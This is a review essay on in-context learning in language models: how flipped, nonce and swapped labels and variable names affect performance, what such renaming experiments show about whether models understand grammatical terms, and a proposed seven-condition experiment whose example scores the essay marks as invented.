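Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the claims that labels hardly matter and that small models ignore flipped labels. They looked at the probability a model gave each label, which can change a lot before the top answer does. When a model could do the task, random labels almost always made these probabilities worse. In another test, models had to identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message. Nearly all the models beat chance, even though the answer couldn't have been in their training data.

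Their results support the toy model's ordering. Models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly, and flipped labels slowest. But with flipped labels, the predictions levelled off at a lower confidence, even when exemplars filled all the available space. The models also gave more weight to exemplars near the end of the prompt. The toy model has neither feature, because in it every exemplar adds the same amount and the total can grow without limit.

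A better formula would give each additional exemplar less weight than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted such a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, with evidence growing as *N*^(1−α), where *N* is the number of exemplars. If α were 0.5, the swapped name in the table would need 16 exemplars to reach 50% instead of four.

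They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 exemplars that showed an assistant answering with a particular personality, such as narcissism. They could also shift the model's starting preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The shift and the exemplars had roughly additive effects on the log-odds, as the formula's separate *w* and *k* × *e* terms would. They fitted the formula with some strengths of the shift left out, and its predictions at those strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personalities. The formula also worked on financial news with rearranged sentiment labels, but nobody appears to have fitted it to variable names.

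Recent tests on small models show why dividing models into just large and small is misleading. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with flipped labels. Their "semantic override rate" could only be zero, because an answer had to match both the true label and the flipped one to count. The paper nevertheless concludes from the zero rate that such models cannot override a label's meaning.

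The exemplars had a large effect. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 90.4% of the reviews in one dataset correctly. After eight flipped exemplars, 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. In the toy model, each exemplar would have added about 0.3 to the log-odds, and about 15 exemplars would be needed for 88% of answers to match. The prompt also kept its instruction to classify reviews as positive or negative, which worked against the exemplars.

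*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, although standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gained the most from additional examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models given only examples performed very poorly with flipped labels and did much better after fine-tuning. The tasks and scoring differ too much to determine from these results how large a model must be to learn flipped labels.

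*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closest to measuring the toy model's two terms. The researchers compared prompts with ordinary and flipped labels to split a model's preference between labels into a part that followed the exemplars and a part that followed the words. The ratio of the word part to the exemplar part was 1.03 in the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters. It fell steadily over four sizes, to 0.73 at 8 billion. With flipped labels, the preference for the exemplars' answer rose from −0.03 to +1.05 on a log-odds scale.

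If that preference is simply the influence of the exemplars minus the influence of the words, then the influence of the words would have grown from very roughly 1 to 2.8, and that of the exemplars from roughly 1 to 3.9. A larger model would then have followed the exemplars more often because their influence grew more, without relying less on the words.

### Writing a name without knowing what it means

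A model may adopt a nonsense word without learning a meaning for it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked small models to decide whether descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" referred to a dog or a cat, but labelled the exemplars at random with `foo`, `bar`, `vex`, `nit` and `orb`. Four models still gave these five words 42% to 67% of the next-token probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. So a model that writes `wug =` in a renamed Code CoT prompt has shown only that it can copy the format. The value after the equals sign is better evidence that it learned the variable's role.

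Liu also gave models eight exemplars all labeled "cat", and then described a dog. Accuracy was at most 12% in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% for balanced labels. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 42% to zero when the eighth exemplar changed from "dog" to "cat". The toy model can't produce so large a change, because one exemplar never adds that much. But a learner that weighs evidence sensibly might, because a single "dog" rules out the theory that the answer is always "cat".

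*Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that models pick up regularities in the prompt and are therefore sensitive to changes in the kind of question, especially with chain-of-thought prompts. A role learned from one type of sentence could fail on another, even with plenty of exemplars. The grammar task required models to generalise across sentence types in this way.

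### Do reasoning models do better?

Two recent studies included models that reason at length before answering. In one of them, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompts gave words new relations to one another, such as an order along a line, and a further task required the model to use these relations. Open-weight models often failed at this task, and adding examples of successful answers didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better, especially when the words were ordered along a line.

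*Semantic Deception* (2025) comes closer to testing swapped names. The researchers replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, gave the model a table of what each one stood for, and asked it to do an addition. In some versions the symbols were unrelated words. In others, the words of the sum formed a sentence, such as "she always brings coffee when visiting her friends", or a request of the kind that models usually answer. The model didn't have to infer any definitions from exemplars, but the words' ordinary meanings could still interfere with the addition, even for reasoning models.

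Both studies suggest that stronger models are better at using new meanings but can still be influenced by old ones. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, and neither study used renamed variables in Code CoT.

### How a small model finds a variable's value

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* describes retrieval in much more detail. The researchers trained a model with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 artificial programs, each with 17 lines. A shortened program might be `k = 2`, `j = k`, `w = j`, then `#w:`, after which the model has to give the value of `w`. To get 2, it has to trace `w` to `j` to `k`. Other lines, such as `b = j`, are distractions. The letters held different values in different programs, so the model couldn't learn that `w` usually means 2.

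The model learned the task in three phases:

1. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer must be a digit, and scored about 12%.
2. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, and its accuracy jumped to 56%. This shortcut worked so often because long chains tended to start near the top of the program.
3. Later in training, it learned to follow the chain from one variable to the next, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9% on new programs.

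The researchers edited the finished model's internal activity to find out how it did this. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to that list. Parts of a layer called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The researchers ran the model on a program, then ran it again with a different starting number, say `k = 5`. They copied one token's list at one layer of the second run into the same place in the first. If the answer changed from 2 to 5, that list must have carried the value at that point.

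The edits showed the value moving along the chain, with different layers handling successive steps. In the example, it would reach the `k` in `j = k`, then the `j` in `w = j`, and finally the `w` in the question. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, so the model reused some components instead of learning each step separately. This explanation is incomplete for chains of four steps, because the edits could trace the value only partway, although the model still answered correctly.

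In a further experiment, the researchers found 10 directions in each list that recorded the number and 26 that recorded the variable's name. Swapping only the number's directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name's directions did so in 87%. The model therefore stored the name and the number in a form that could be edited separately, which using a name as a pointer requires.

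The model kept the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer was on the first line, it usually copied the number straight to the end of the program in an early layer, and it used the slower method when the shortcut would fail. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* therefore gives a reason for caution about high scores, because a model can have a general method for tracking variables and still answer easy questions without it.

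These letters were meaningless but very familiar after so much training, and each program stated every value. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues removed the stated values in *In-Context Algebra* (2025). They trained small transformers on facts such as `dc = c`, in which each letter stood for an element of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such as adding hours on a clock. The letters stood for different elements in each sequence, so the model had to work out their meanings from the facts.

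The model learned to copy a fact it had already seen and, where useful, to reverse it, so that `ck = f` suggested `kc = f`. It could also recognise the element that acts like zero in addition, inferring `dp = p` from `dc = c`. It also ruled out answers that other facts had already used up. Accuracy rose with the number of facts, and larger groups needed more of them, in line with the toy model's *k* × *e*. The model was much worse at chaining several facts together, scoring about 60% on sequences designed to require this.

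### Do large models work the same way?

Some evidence suggests that large models use similar processes. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* cites a study that traced variable lookup in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one other component. It also cites work that found internal markers linking things to their attributes in every sufficiently large model of two families. These results make it plausible that large models can use arbitrary names as pointers, but they don't show that models do so in every prompt.

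In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to the roles in the grammar task. They gave sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse" to three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and asked who had treated someone. "The nurse treated the doctor" contains the same concepts, so a model has to record which person has which role.

A simple classifier could identify the roles almost perfectly from a model's full internal activity, but it performed close to chance when given only the small part that other researchers had found could be translated into words. Pushing the activity in that part towards one role changed the models' reports about who did what, but it changed which person the model linked to the role no more than control pushes did. Removing that part caused damage specific to role assignment in only one of the three models.

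A model might store a nonce name's role separately from the words it could use to describe that role. Dawlah and colleagues' experiment is evidence that large models contain role information, but it used ordinary nouns in ordinary sentences, so it doesn't show whether `wug` would get a role in the same way. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier reads.

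Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose that models learn binding late because frequent, easily predicted tokens such as `=` and `;` dominate the weight updates early in training, while links between distant variables have little influence. In a small model trained on artificial code, the updates for variables suddenly grew once the model had learned the punctuation. Writing out intermediate steps should help, because each step gives the model a shorter link to learn. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a training method designed to strengthen links between variables improved binding more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the theory some practical support beyond tiny models.

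The main limitation of the small models is that they never learned English, so a letter could not mislead them in the way that `total` might mislead a model trained on real code. Researchers can use them to study how a network learns from exemplars when the toy model's *w* is zero, but not to measure how large *w* is in GPT-4 or its successors.

### Does training on meaningful names matter?

Another way to study names is to remove them from the training data. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*, trained models with 124 million parameters on four versions of a Python dataset. They then tested the models on two sets of English reasoning questions, with three exemplars each. The scores are the share of correct answers.

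| Training data | Formal logic | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | 34% | 5% |
| Comments removed | 23% | 4% |
| Comments removed, identifiers shuffled | 0% | 0% |
| Comments removed, identifiers replaced with random strings | 0% | 1% |

Shuffling the identifiers broke the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses that variable. The random strings were meant to remove the English words. Uchiyama and colleagues take the results as evidence that models learn something about meaning from these links and can apply it to logic.

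The scores are too low to support that. The logic questions have three possible answers, "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", so 34% is about what a model would get by guessing. A score of zero means the model didn't guess among them. A model trained on English web pages also scored zero, and its sample outputs were rambling or gave answers other than those three. The experiment seems to mainly measure whether a model could follow the answer format. With comments and identifiers removed, the code used for training also contained very little English, which is enough to explain failure on questions written in English.

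### Size, code or instruction tuning?

Model size is the best-supported explanation for why some models learn meaningless names more easily than others. Larger versions of the same model usually gained more from each exemplar in the PaLM experiments, Pan and colleagues' three model families, and the 2026 measurements of words against exemplars. The improvement looks gradual, and the size a model needs depends on the task and the number of exemplars.

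Training on code doesn't explain much of this ability by itself. All three Codex models in Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests had trained on code, but only the newest learned to use `foo` and `bar` on the two hardest tasks, and even it did badly with nonsense names in the grammar task. Code training could make a model rely on names more, since programmers mostly choose accurate ones, but none of these studies tested this.

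Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, has mixed effects. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. With `foo` and `bar` as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM and nearly matched a PaLM almost eight times its size. With flipped labels, however, no Flan-PaLM model followed the exemplars more often than guessing would, while PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31%. Instruction tuning seems to have increased both *e* and *w*, so it should help with nonsense names and could hurt with swapped ones.

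GPT-4 doesn't fit that pattern, because neither nonce nor swapped names noticeably lowered its score on the grammar task. Both results would make sense if GPT-4 learned more from each exemplar, so its greater size or general ability is a better guess at the cause than instruction tuning. But the exemplars were ambiguous, so GPT-4 probably also relied on its knowledge of English.

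## What do these results show about whether a model understands the words?

Mueller and colleagues write that code-davinci-002 "may usably understand and rely on" words like "subject" and "verb", while GPT-4 "may or may not understand" them. They base both of these cautious conclusions about understanding on whether accuracy changed. Such conclusions could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

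| Claim | What it means for `main_subject` | Can renaming test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The name affects the output | The model's answers change when the name changes | Yes |
| The name's meaning is a cue | The ordinary sense of "subject" helps the model choose what to store | Yes, if the new name differs only in meaning |
| The model can apply the term | It finds the subject in new sentences of many kinds | Only indirectly |
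| The model understands the term more fully | It can also explain what a subject is, connect it with verb agreement and notice when somebody misuses the word | No |

The renaming scores show that names affected code-davinci-002's output on the grammar task. They are evidence that the model can apply the terms only because a cue that raises accuracy must be at least roughly right, and a rough association might be enough to raise it. In every example that Mueller and colleagues print, the main subject is the first two words of the sentence, such as "The salamanders" or "My zebras". A model could therefore fill in `main_subject` perfectly by copying two words, without knowing what a subject is. The main verb phrase is harder to find by position, because a clause with its own verb may come before it.

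### What a drop in accuracy shows

Nonce names could have hurt code-davinci-002 by removing meaning or just by being unfamiliar. Swapped names seem to offer a way to separate these explanations, because they use familiar words but replace the right hint with a false one. If meaning was what mattered, swapped names should do more harm than nonce names. But the model scored 83% with swapped names and 76% with nonce names, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

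It would be a mistake to conclude that meaning didn't matter. Suppose that the costs simply add up. Let *m* be the cost of losing the right meaning, *u* the cost of an unfamiliar word and *f* the cost of a false hint. The two drops are then:

- Nonce names: *m* + *u* = 21 points
- Swapped names: *m* + *f* = 15 points

One solution is *m* = 15, *u* = 6 and *f* = 0, which would mean that most of the damage came from losing the right meaning. Another is *m* = 0, *u* = 21 and *f* = 15, which would mean that losing the right meaning did no harm, while false hints did a lot. The scores fit both solutions. In either case, *m* and *f*, which are both effects of meaning, add up to 15.

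The swapped names are therefore better evidence than the nonce names that code-davinci-002 used the words' meanings. A name like `main_object` is no rarer than `main_subject`, so unfamiliarity can't explain the 15-point drop. However, the researchers tuned the original prompt, so any change to it might have lowered the score. Ruling this out would require a control that changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

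Unfamiliarity could account for much of the 21-point drop, so the drop doesn't measure how much meaning matters. Code-davinci-002 also can't have simply followed the ordinary meaning of each name. If it had, it would have stored a noun phrase in `main_object`, where the exemplars put the verb phrase, and could hardly have scored 83% unless it ignored its variables when writing the question.

An experiment on parts of speech produced the pattern one would expect if meaning were the main cause. In *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) gave GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, ten sentences in which every word had a label such as NOUN or ADJ, and had it label the words of a new sentence. Replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers lowered its score by 25.8%. Shuffling them, so that NOUN might stand for adjectives, lowered it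 by 50.5%. When the task was to find the names of people, places and organisations, the same changes lowered the score by 30.5% and 65.9%.

The errors are more informative than the scores. In 61.4% of its mistakes with shuffled labels, GPT-NeoX gave a word its usual label instead of the one in the exemplars. For nouns, the figure was 93.9%. Confusion alone would not explain why the model returned to the usual labels so often. Mueller and colleagues give no such breakdown of code-davinci-002's errors with swapped names.

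Blevins and colleagues' results for labels that happened not to appear in the exemplars are particularly relevant to a task about auxiliaries. GPT-NeoX labelled about half the adjectives correctly without having seen ADJ, but almost none of the auxiliaries without having seen AUX. When the labels were shuffled, accuracy fell to near zero for adjectives and barely changed for auxiliaries. A misleading label seems to have done harm mainly where the model already strongly associated the label with its meaning, though two labels are limited evidence.

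The model may have learned those strong associations from a narrow source. Blevins and colleagues searched its training data and found tables of words with these same labels, including about 33,000 entries for NOUN, but no sign of the test sentences. They got the 25.8% figure using plain numbers as labels. Numbers are familiar and easy to copy, so *u* was probably small. With names like `wug`, the gap between meaningless and misleading labels might have been smaller.

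### What an unchanged score shows

GPT-4 scored about the same whether the variable names were meaningful or nonsense. Several different kinds of model could have produced that result, and the table below compares them with two that would have lost accuracy.

| Hypothetical model | Does it know what a subject is? | Effect of nonce names |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the exemplars which words go under each name | No | Little or none |
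| Ignores its own steps and writes the question from its experience of English | Perhaps | None |
| Recognises `wug` as what grammar books call the subject | Yes | Little or none |
| Knows the word "subject" but can't work out what `wug` stands for | Yes | Large drop |
| Loosely associates "subject" with nouns near the start of a sentence | Barely | Some drop |

A model's drop in accuracy with nonsense names doesn't measure how well it understands the words. A model that understands them better could even have a smaller drop. Someone who knows grammar well and sees eight examples in which "wug" is always the subject will soon translate the word and carry on, while a beginner who has just learned the term "subject" may be lost without it. For this reason, "may or may not understand" is the right description of GPT-4.

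### Instructions that made little difference

If a model scores the same with nonsense variable names as with meaningful ones, that arguably counts against it. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick call sensitivity to a prompt's meaning "necessary—but not sufficient" for understanding language. If that were true of variable names, code-davinci-002 would have met this requirement and GPT-4 would not.

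Webson and Pavlick studied instructions. Their models had to judge whether one piece of text followed from another, a task called natural language inference. Some prompts asked for this judgement, while others asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or included an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. Models trained on a few examples generally learned as fast with the irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. T0++, a model fine-tuned on many kinds of instruction, scored 78% without any examples when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a sensible question. If it had been judging grammar, it would have answered yes every time, because all the texts were grammatical, and scored 52.7%.

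They considered two explanations in which a model understands an instruction. It might be unable to do the task, or it might not comply. Neither explanation fitted well. The models could do the task once they had examples, and they did much worse with no text between the two passages, so the prompt had some effect on them.

The models were more sensitive to the answer words. At 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points lower when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped. Arbitrary answers such as "cat" and "dog" also made learning much slower. Webson and Pavlick count this as a positive result, since a model that understands "yes" should do worse when its meaning is reversed. But an absurd question with yes/no answers often worked better than a sensible question with "cat" and "dog", which is the opposite of what they would expect from people.

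Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) later tested that kind of expectation in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found it partly wrong. They gave similar prompts to people, who also did well with irrelevant sentences. When a remark about Middle English separated the two texts, people judged the inference correctly 79% of the time, and four models did so between 67% and 83% of the time. People apparently defaulted to judging inference when the instructions made no sense.

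People responded to misleading instructions differently from most models. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people answered that question, while T0++ and GPT-4 answered as if it had asked about inference. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 still behaved more like people than the other three models did, although the results varied a lot.

The human results weaken the idea that understanding words requires being sensitive to changes in them. People understand instructions, yet can do just as well without them when the rest of the prompt makes the task obvious. The exemplars in the grammar prompt may make meaningful variable names unnecessary in the same way. Swapped names also differ somewhat from misleading instructions, because eight consistent examples have redefined them. A person who followed the ordinary meaning of `main_object` in that prompt would be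 wrong. Mueller and colleagues report no human scores for the renamed prompts, so it isn't clear how many people would make that mistake.

### Grammatical terms in the reasoning steps

If a model understands words like "subject" and "object", writing them down should help it with problems that depend on grammar. Mueller and colleagues tested this with HANS, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, designed to detect three shortcuts. A model using any of these shortcuts will answer yes whenever the second sentence closely resembles the first or part of it, so it will be right on every question whose correct answer is yes and wrong on all the others.

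The researchers compared prompts that gave only the answers with prompts that first described the grammar in prose. One printed example identifies "regulations" as the agent in both sentences and "emissions" as the object, then gives the answer yes. The table shows accuracy on questions whose correct answer was no, with 100 for each shortcut.

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence | code-davinci-002, without and with steps | GPT-4, without and with steps |
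|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The lawyer was advised by the actor | The lawyer advised the actor | 99%, 94% | 94%, 92% |
| Consecutive words | The actor near the doctor danced | The doctor danced | 70%, 48% | 48%, 46% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the doctor ran | The artist slept | 74%, 35% | 49%, 35% |
| Average | | | 81%, 59% | 64%, 58% |

The steps lowered accuracy on these questions for eight of the ten models. The loss for code-davinci-002 is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4's average fell by 6 points, but the margin of error is about 8, so the steps may not have affected it.

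Some of the change was a general shift towards answering yes. When the correct answer was yes, code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 92% to 97%, while GPT-4's stayed at 97%. Averaged across the two kinds of question, accuracy fell by 8.5 points for code-davinci-002 and 3 for GPT-4.

The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea that the terms gave code-davinci-002 access to grammar. Anyone who can find the subject of "danced" knows that the actor danced and the doctor may not have. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 48% when the prompt encouraged it to identify subjects and verbs. In the third row, identifying the subject doesn't help, because the answer depends on the word "if".

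Models could also apply the terms wrongly. In a sample output for the question about the lawyer, the model correctly names the lawyer as the subject of the first sentence but names the actor as the subject of the second. It also swaps the two sentences' verbs, and it answers yes. The paper doesn't identify the model or report how often such mistakes occur.

Even correct labels might not have led the models to the right answer. The lawyer is the grammatical subject of both sentences, which makes them look more alike than they are, but the agent, the one who does the advising, differs. The printed exemplar also doesn't explain how its grammatical labels lead to the answer. So HANS shows that these models often couldn't make good use of grammatical terms in prose, but it doesn't measure how often they identified a subject correctly. HANS also has no Code CoT version, and in the question task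 code-davinci-002 did much better when the terms were variable names.

### Knowing a language and knowing the words for its grammar

Most fluent English speakers form questions correctly without knowing the word "auxiliary". A language model can likewise have a good command of grammar without knowing grammatical terms well, so a test that depends on those terms may underestimate the model's command of grammar.

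In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what language models have learned. The first is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to sentences directly. A model that has learned English should assign a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". The second is to ask the model which sentence is better, or whether a sentence is good English. Hu and Levy call this second method metalinguistic, meaning that it uses language to talk about language.

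Hu and Levy ran four experiments with six models, and measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked better than asking it questions about language. The more a question differed from ordinary next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer such questions correctly isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) extends this point to smaller models, arguing that the added demands of answering a question can hide their abilities.

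Code-davinci-002's errors with renamed variables may be a case where prompting underestimates a model's grammatical knowledge. The model might have given the correct question a higher probability than the incorrect one in a direct comparison, but still have produced the incorrect one after a page of code about `wug` and `dax`. Mueller and colleagues think that prompting underestimates this knowledge even more when the test sentences differ in structure from the exemplars, as theirs did.

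The underestimate may not exist for large models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Asking was more accurate for models with at least 70 billion parameters, while the direct method was more accurate for smaller ones.

The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, even when both were accurate overall. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, so the answers didn't seem to draw on its own grammar. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge models show when asked is real, but distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities.

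That separation makes the renaming results harder to interpret. A variable name such as `main_auxiliary` could help a model by connecting the task with what it has read about grammar, but the question it writes depends mostly on its ordinary command of English. GPT-4 could have had both kinds of knowledge and needed only its command of English.

### Tests of the terms themselves

Researchers can also ask a model to analyse a sentence. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) did this in *Large linguistic models*, whose 2025 revision includes the same release of GPT-4 that Mueller and colleagues used. One task involved movement, the linguists' term for when a word such as an auxiliary appears at the front of a question instead of in its usual place. The models had to draw a tree diagram of a sentence and mark where the word had moved from. The 30 new sentences included several kinds of movement,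 including the kind found in yes/no questions.

Three graduate students in linguistics graded the diagrams. GPT-4 got 20% right, and o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, got 93%. GPT-4 moved auxiliaries almost perfectly in the grammar task but rarely drew a correct diagram of movement. Using a construction and analysing it seem to be separate abilities in GPT-4, as they are in people.

But the task was much harder than recognising a subject. The models had to follow a particular linguistic theory and write the diagram in a specialised computer language, and the older ones often made errors in the code. GPT-4 may therefore have understood `main_subject` despite scoring 20%. Its perfect score on another task, saying whether a sentence contained a phrase nested inside a similar phrase, is even weaker evidence of what it understood. All 30 sentences contained one, so a model could score 100%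 by always saying yes.

What counts as metalinguistic ability has also changed, because the tests have become more demanding. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (2023) cites earlier work by the same three linguists as showing that GPT-4 was the first language model with this ability. In their 2025 revision, Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 may be the first.

In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) came closer to testing whether a model can apply terms like "subject", "verb" and "object" to new cases. They asked models to rewrite English sentences to fit the grammar of an invented language. In a language with verb-subject-object order, for example, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". The test used 45 sentences and nine grammars.

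Models' performance varied widely, and they did better with common word orders than rare ones. In principle, somebody who can identify the subject, verb and object can put them in any order. Taguchi and Sproat make this point about object–verb–subject order, which is very rare in the world's languages but no harder to produce than subject–object–verb. If a model can produce only the common orders, its understanding of these terms may depend partly on the patterns in which they usually appeared in its training data. The nine invented languages also differed in several other grammatical features, so word order may not explain all of the difference in performance.

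Some tests with similar names measure something else. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) asked models about documented features of 2,660 languages, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% correct, but no model beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was higher for languages with a large presence online. A linguist who knew what an adjective was could also fail this test for not knowing enough about obscure languages.

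Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) point out in *Speaking of Language* that metalinguistic abilities remain understudied. The best-known results come from old models, and o1's advantage over GPT-4 suggests that a current reasoning model would do much better at formal analysis. Even then, we wouldn't know whether it used the meaning of `main_subject` while filling in a program.

### Does being able to use a word count as understanding it?

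Mueller and colleagues can reasonably defend their claim by pointing to the word "usably". A teacher checks whether a pupil understands "subject" by asking the pupil to find the subjects of new sentences. If a model can do the same, and does it better when the prompt uses "subject" than when it uses `wug`, it understands the word in a practical sense. If we required something more, such as human-like thought, we couldn't test the claim by looking at answers, and nobody applies that standard to the pupil.

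Webson and Pavlick, by contrast, argue that good performance under normal conditions isn't enough to show understanding if a model also succeeds under conditions in which people would fail, because that suggests it is doing something different. The grammar task gives their argument some support. A model might do well by copying the first two words as the subject, and any shortcut that gives the right answer on every test sentence would score the same as real knowledge. But a process that differs from a person's could still amount to understanding, and Webson's later study is a reason not to guess what people would do.

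Researchers also disagree about what a model's errors mean. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence, or knowledge, and its answers to prompts as its performance, which may fall short of that knowledge. They cite the linguist Roni Katzir for the opposing view that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since it can't be tired or short of time. The 21 additional errors that code-davinci-002 made with nonce names would be gaps in its knowledge on Katzir's view, but on Hu and Levy's they might only show that the prompt made its knowledge harder to use. Hu and Levy's reading fits better here, because the same model handled the same kinds of sentences when the names were familiar.

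Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can't show how their models work. A model might represent sentence structure well but rely more on superficial features, or it might use a collection of rules of thumb that happen to work on most sentences. They recommend studying the models' internal activity to find out.

The more modest reading of "usably understand" seems justified for code-davinci-002 if it means only that a grammatical term's ordinary meaning probably helped the model in this prompt. This doesn't show that the model can apply the term in general, and HANS is a reason to doubt that it can. Changing the sentences would be a better test than changing the names. In "Near the barn my zebras haven't eaten", the first two words are "Near the", so only a model with some idea of what a subject is would store "my zebras".

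## How can an experiment separate reliance on names from reasoning?

Replacing `main_auxiliary` with `wug` removes a hint about what to store, introduces an unfamiliar word and shortens the name, so a single comparison can't show which of these changes mattered. Seven conditions can largely separate their effects, as long as the chain-of-thought steps help with the task.

### A version of the question task that needs its steps

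The original question task had two weaknesses as a test of whether a model relies on names or reasoning. Its exemplars fitted two rules, so a model given nonsense names could not work out by reasoning which rule was intended. The task also asked for ordinary English questions, which a fluent model can write while ignoring the variables.

A new version can avoid both problems. Half of its eight exemplars should have a clause in the subject, so that only moving the main auxiliary fits them all. The questions should follow a word order that English doesn't have: auxiliary, object, subject, verb. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the steps would be:

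```
main_auxiliary = "haven't"
main_object = "the peacocks"
main_subject = "my zebras that have admired the newt"
main_verb = "observed"
question = [main_auxiliary, main_object, main_subject, main_verb]
```

The answer is "Haven't the peacocks my zebras that have admired the newt observed?" Models rarely write such questions. Copying the first two words also no longer gives the subject, because `main_subject` must include the clause "that have admired the newt".

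The test sentences should contain types of clause that the exemplars lack, as in "The zebra that the yaks have admired has observed the newt". Both auxiliaries in this sentence are positive, so a model can't choose which one to move by picking the one without "not". An answer should count as correct only if the whole question is right.

### Seven sets of steps

The table shows what happens to one variable, the one that holds the auxiliary. The scores are invented.

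| Condition | Name of the variable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | `main_auxiliary` | 90% |
| Synonym | `primary_auxiliary` | 88% |
| Placeholder | `var3` | 79% |
| Nonce | `wug` in every exemplar | 75% |
| Inconsistent nonce | `wug` in one exemplar, `dax` in the next | 65% |
| Swapped | `main_object` | 62% |
| No steps | None | 60% |

Comparing the meaningful names with the synonyms shows how much a change of wording alone affects the results. This check is useful because small changes can affect some models even when the names stay the same. When Shen and colleagues inserted code that did nothing, without renaming anything, GPT-3.5's accuracy at matching code with descriptions fell from 78.3% to 64.0%. The other three models' accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

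Replacing synonyms with placeholders removes the names' meaning but keeps the names familiar. Replacing the placeholders with nonce names then makes the names unfamiliar too.

The swapped condition gives each part of the sentence a name that belongs to another part: `main_object` holds the auxiliary, `main_subject` the object, `main_verb` the subject and `main_auxiliary` the verb. If a model fills in each variable according to its ordinary meaning and then follows the last line, it will write "The peacocks my zebras that have admired the newt observed haven't?" Four parts can go in 23 wrong orders, so a model that was merely confused would seldom produce this one.

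When names are inconsistent across exemplars, each exemplar is still a correct program in which each name refers to one part. The model loses only what it could have carried over from one exemplar to the next. The condition without steps gives the same eight sentences and questions with no code between them.

### Four measures

Writing *A* for accuracy, the main measures are:

- Label effect = *A*(meaningful) − *A*(nonce)
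- Misdirection = *A*(nonce) − *A*(swapped)
- Binding effect = *A*(consistent nonce) − *A*(inconsistent nonce)
- Share of the benefit due to names = label effect / (*A*(meaningful) − *A*(no steps))

The invented scores give a label effect of 15 points, a misdirection of 13 and a binding effect of 10. Of the 15 points in the label effect, 2 come from changing the wording at all, 9 from losing the meaning and 4 from using unfamiliar words. Without the synonym and placeholder conditions, an experimenter might attribute all 15 to meaning.

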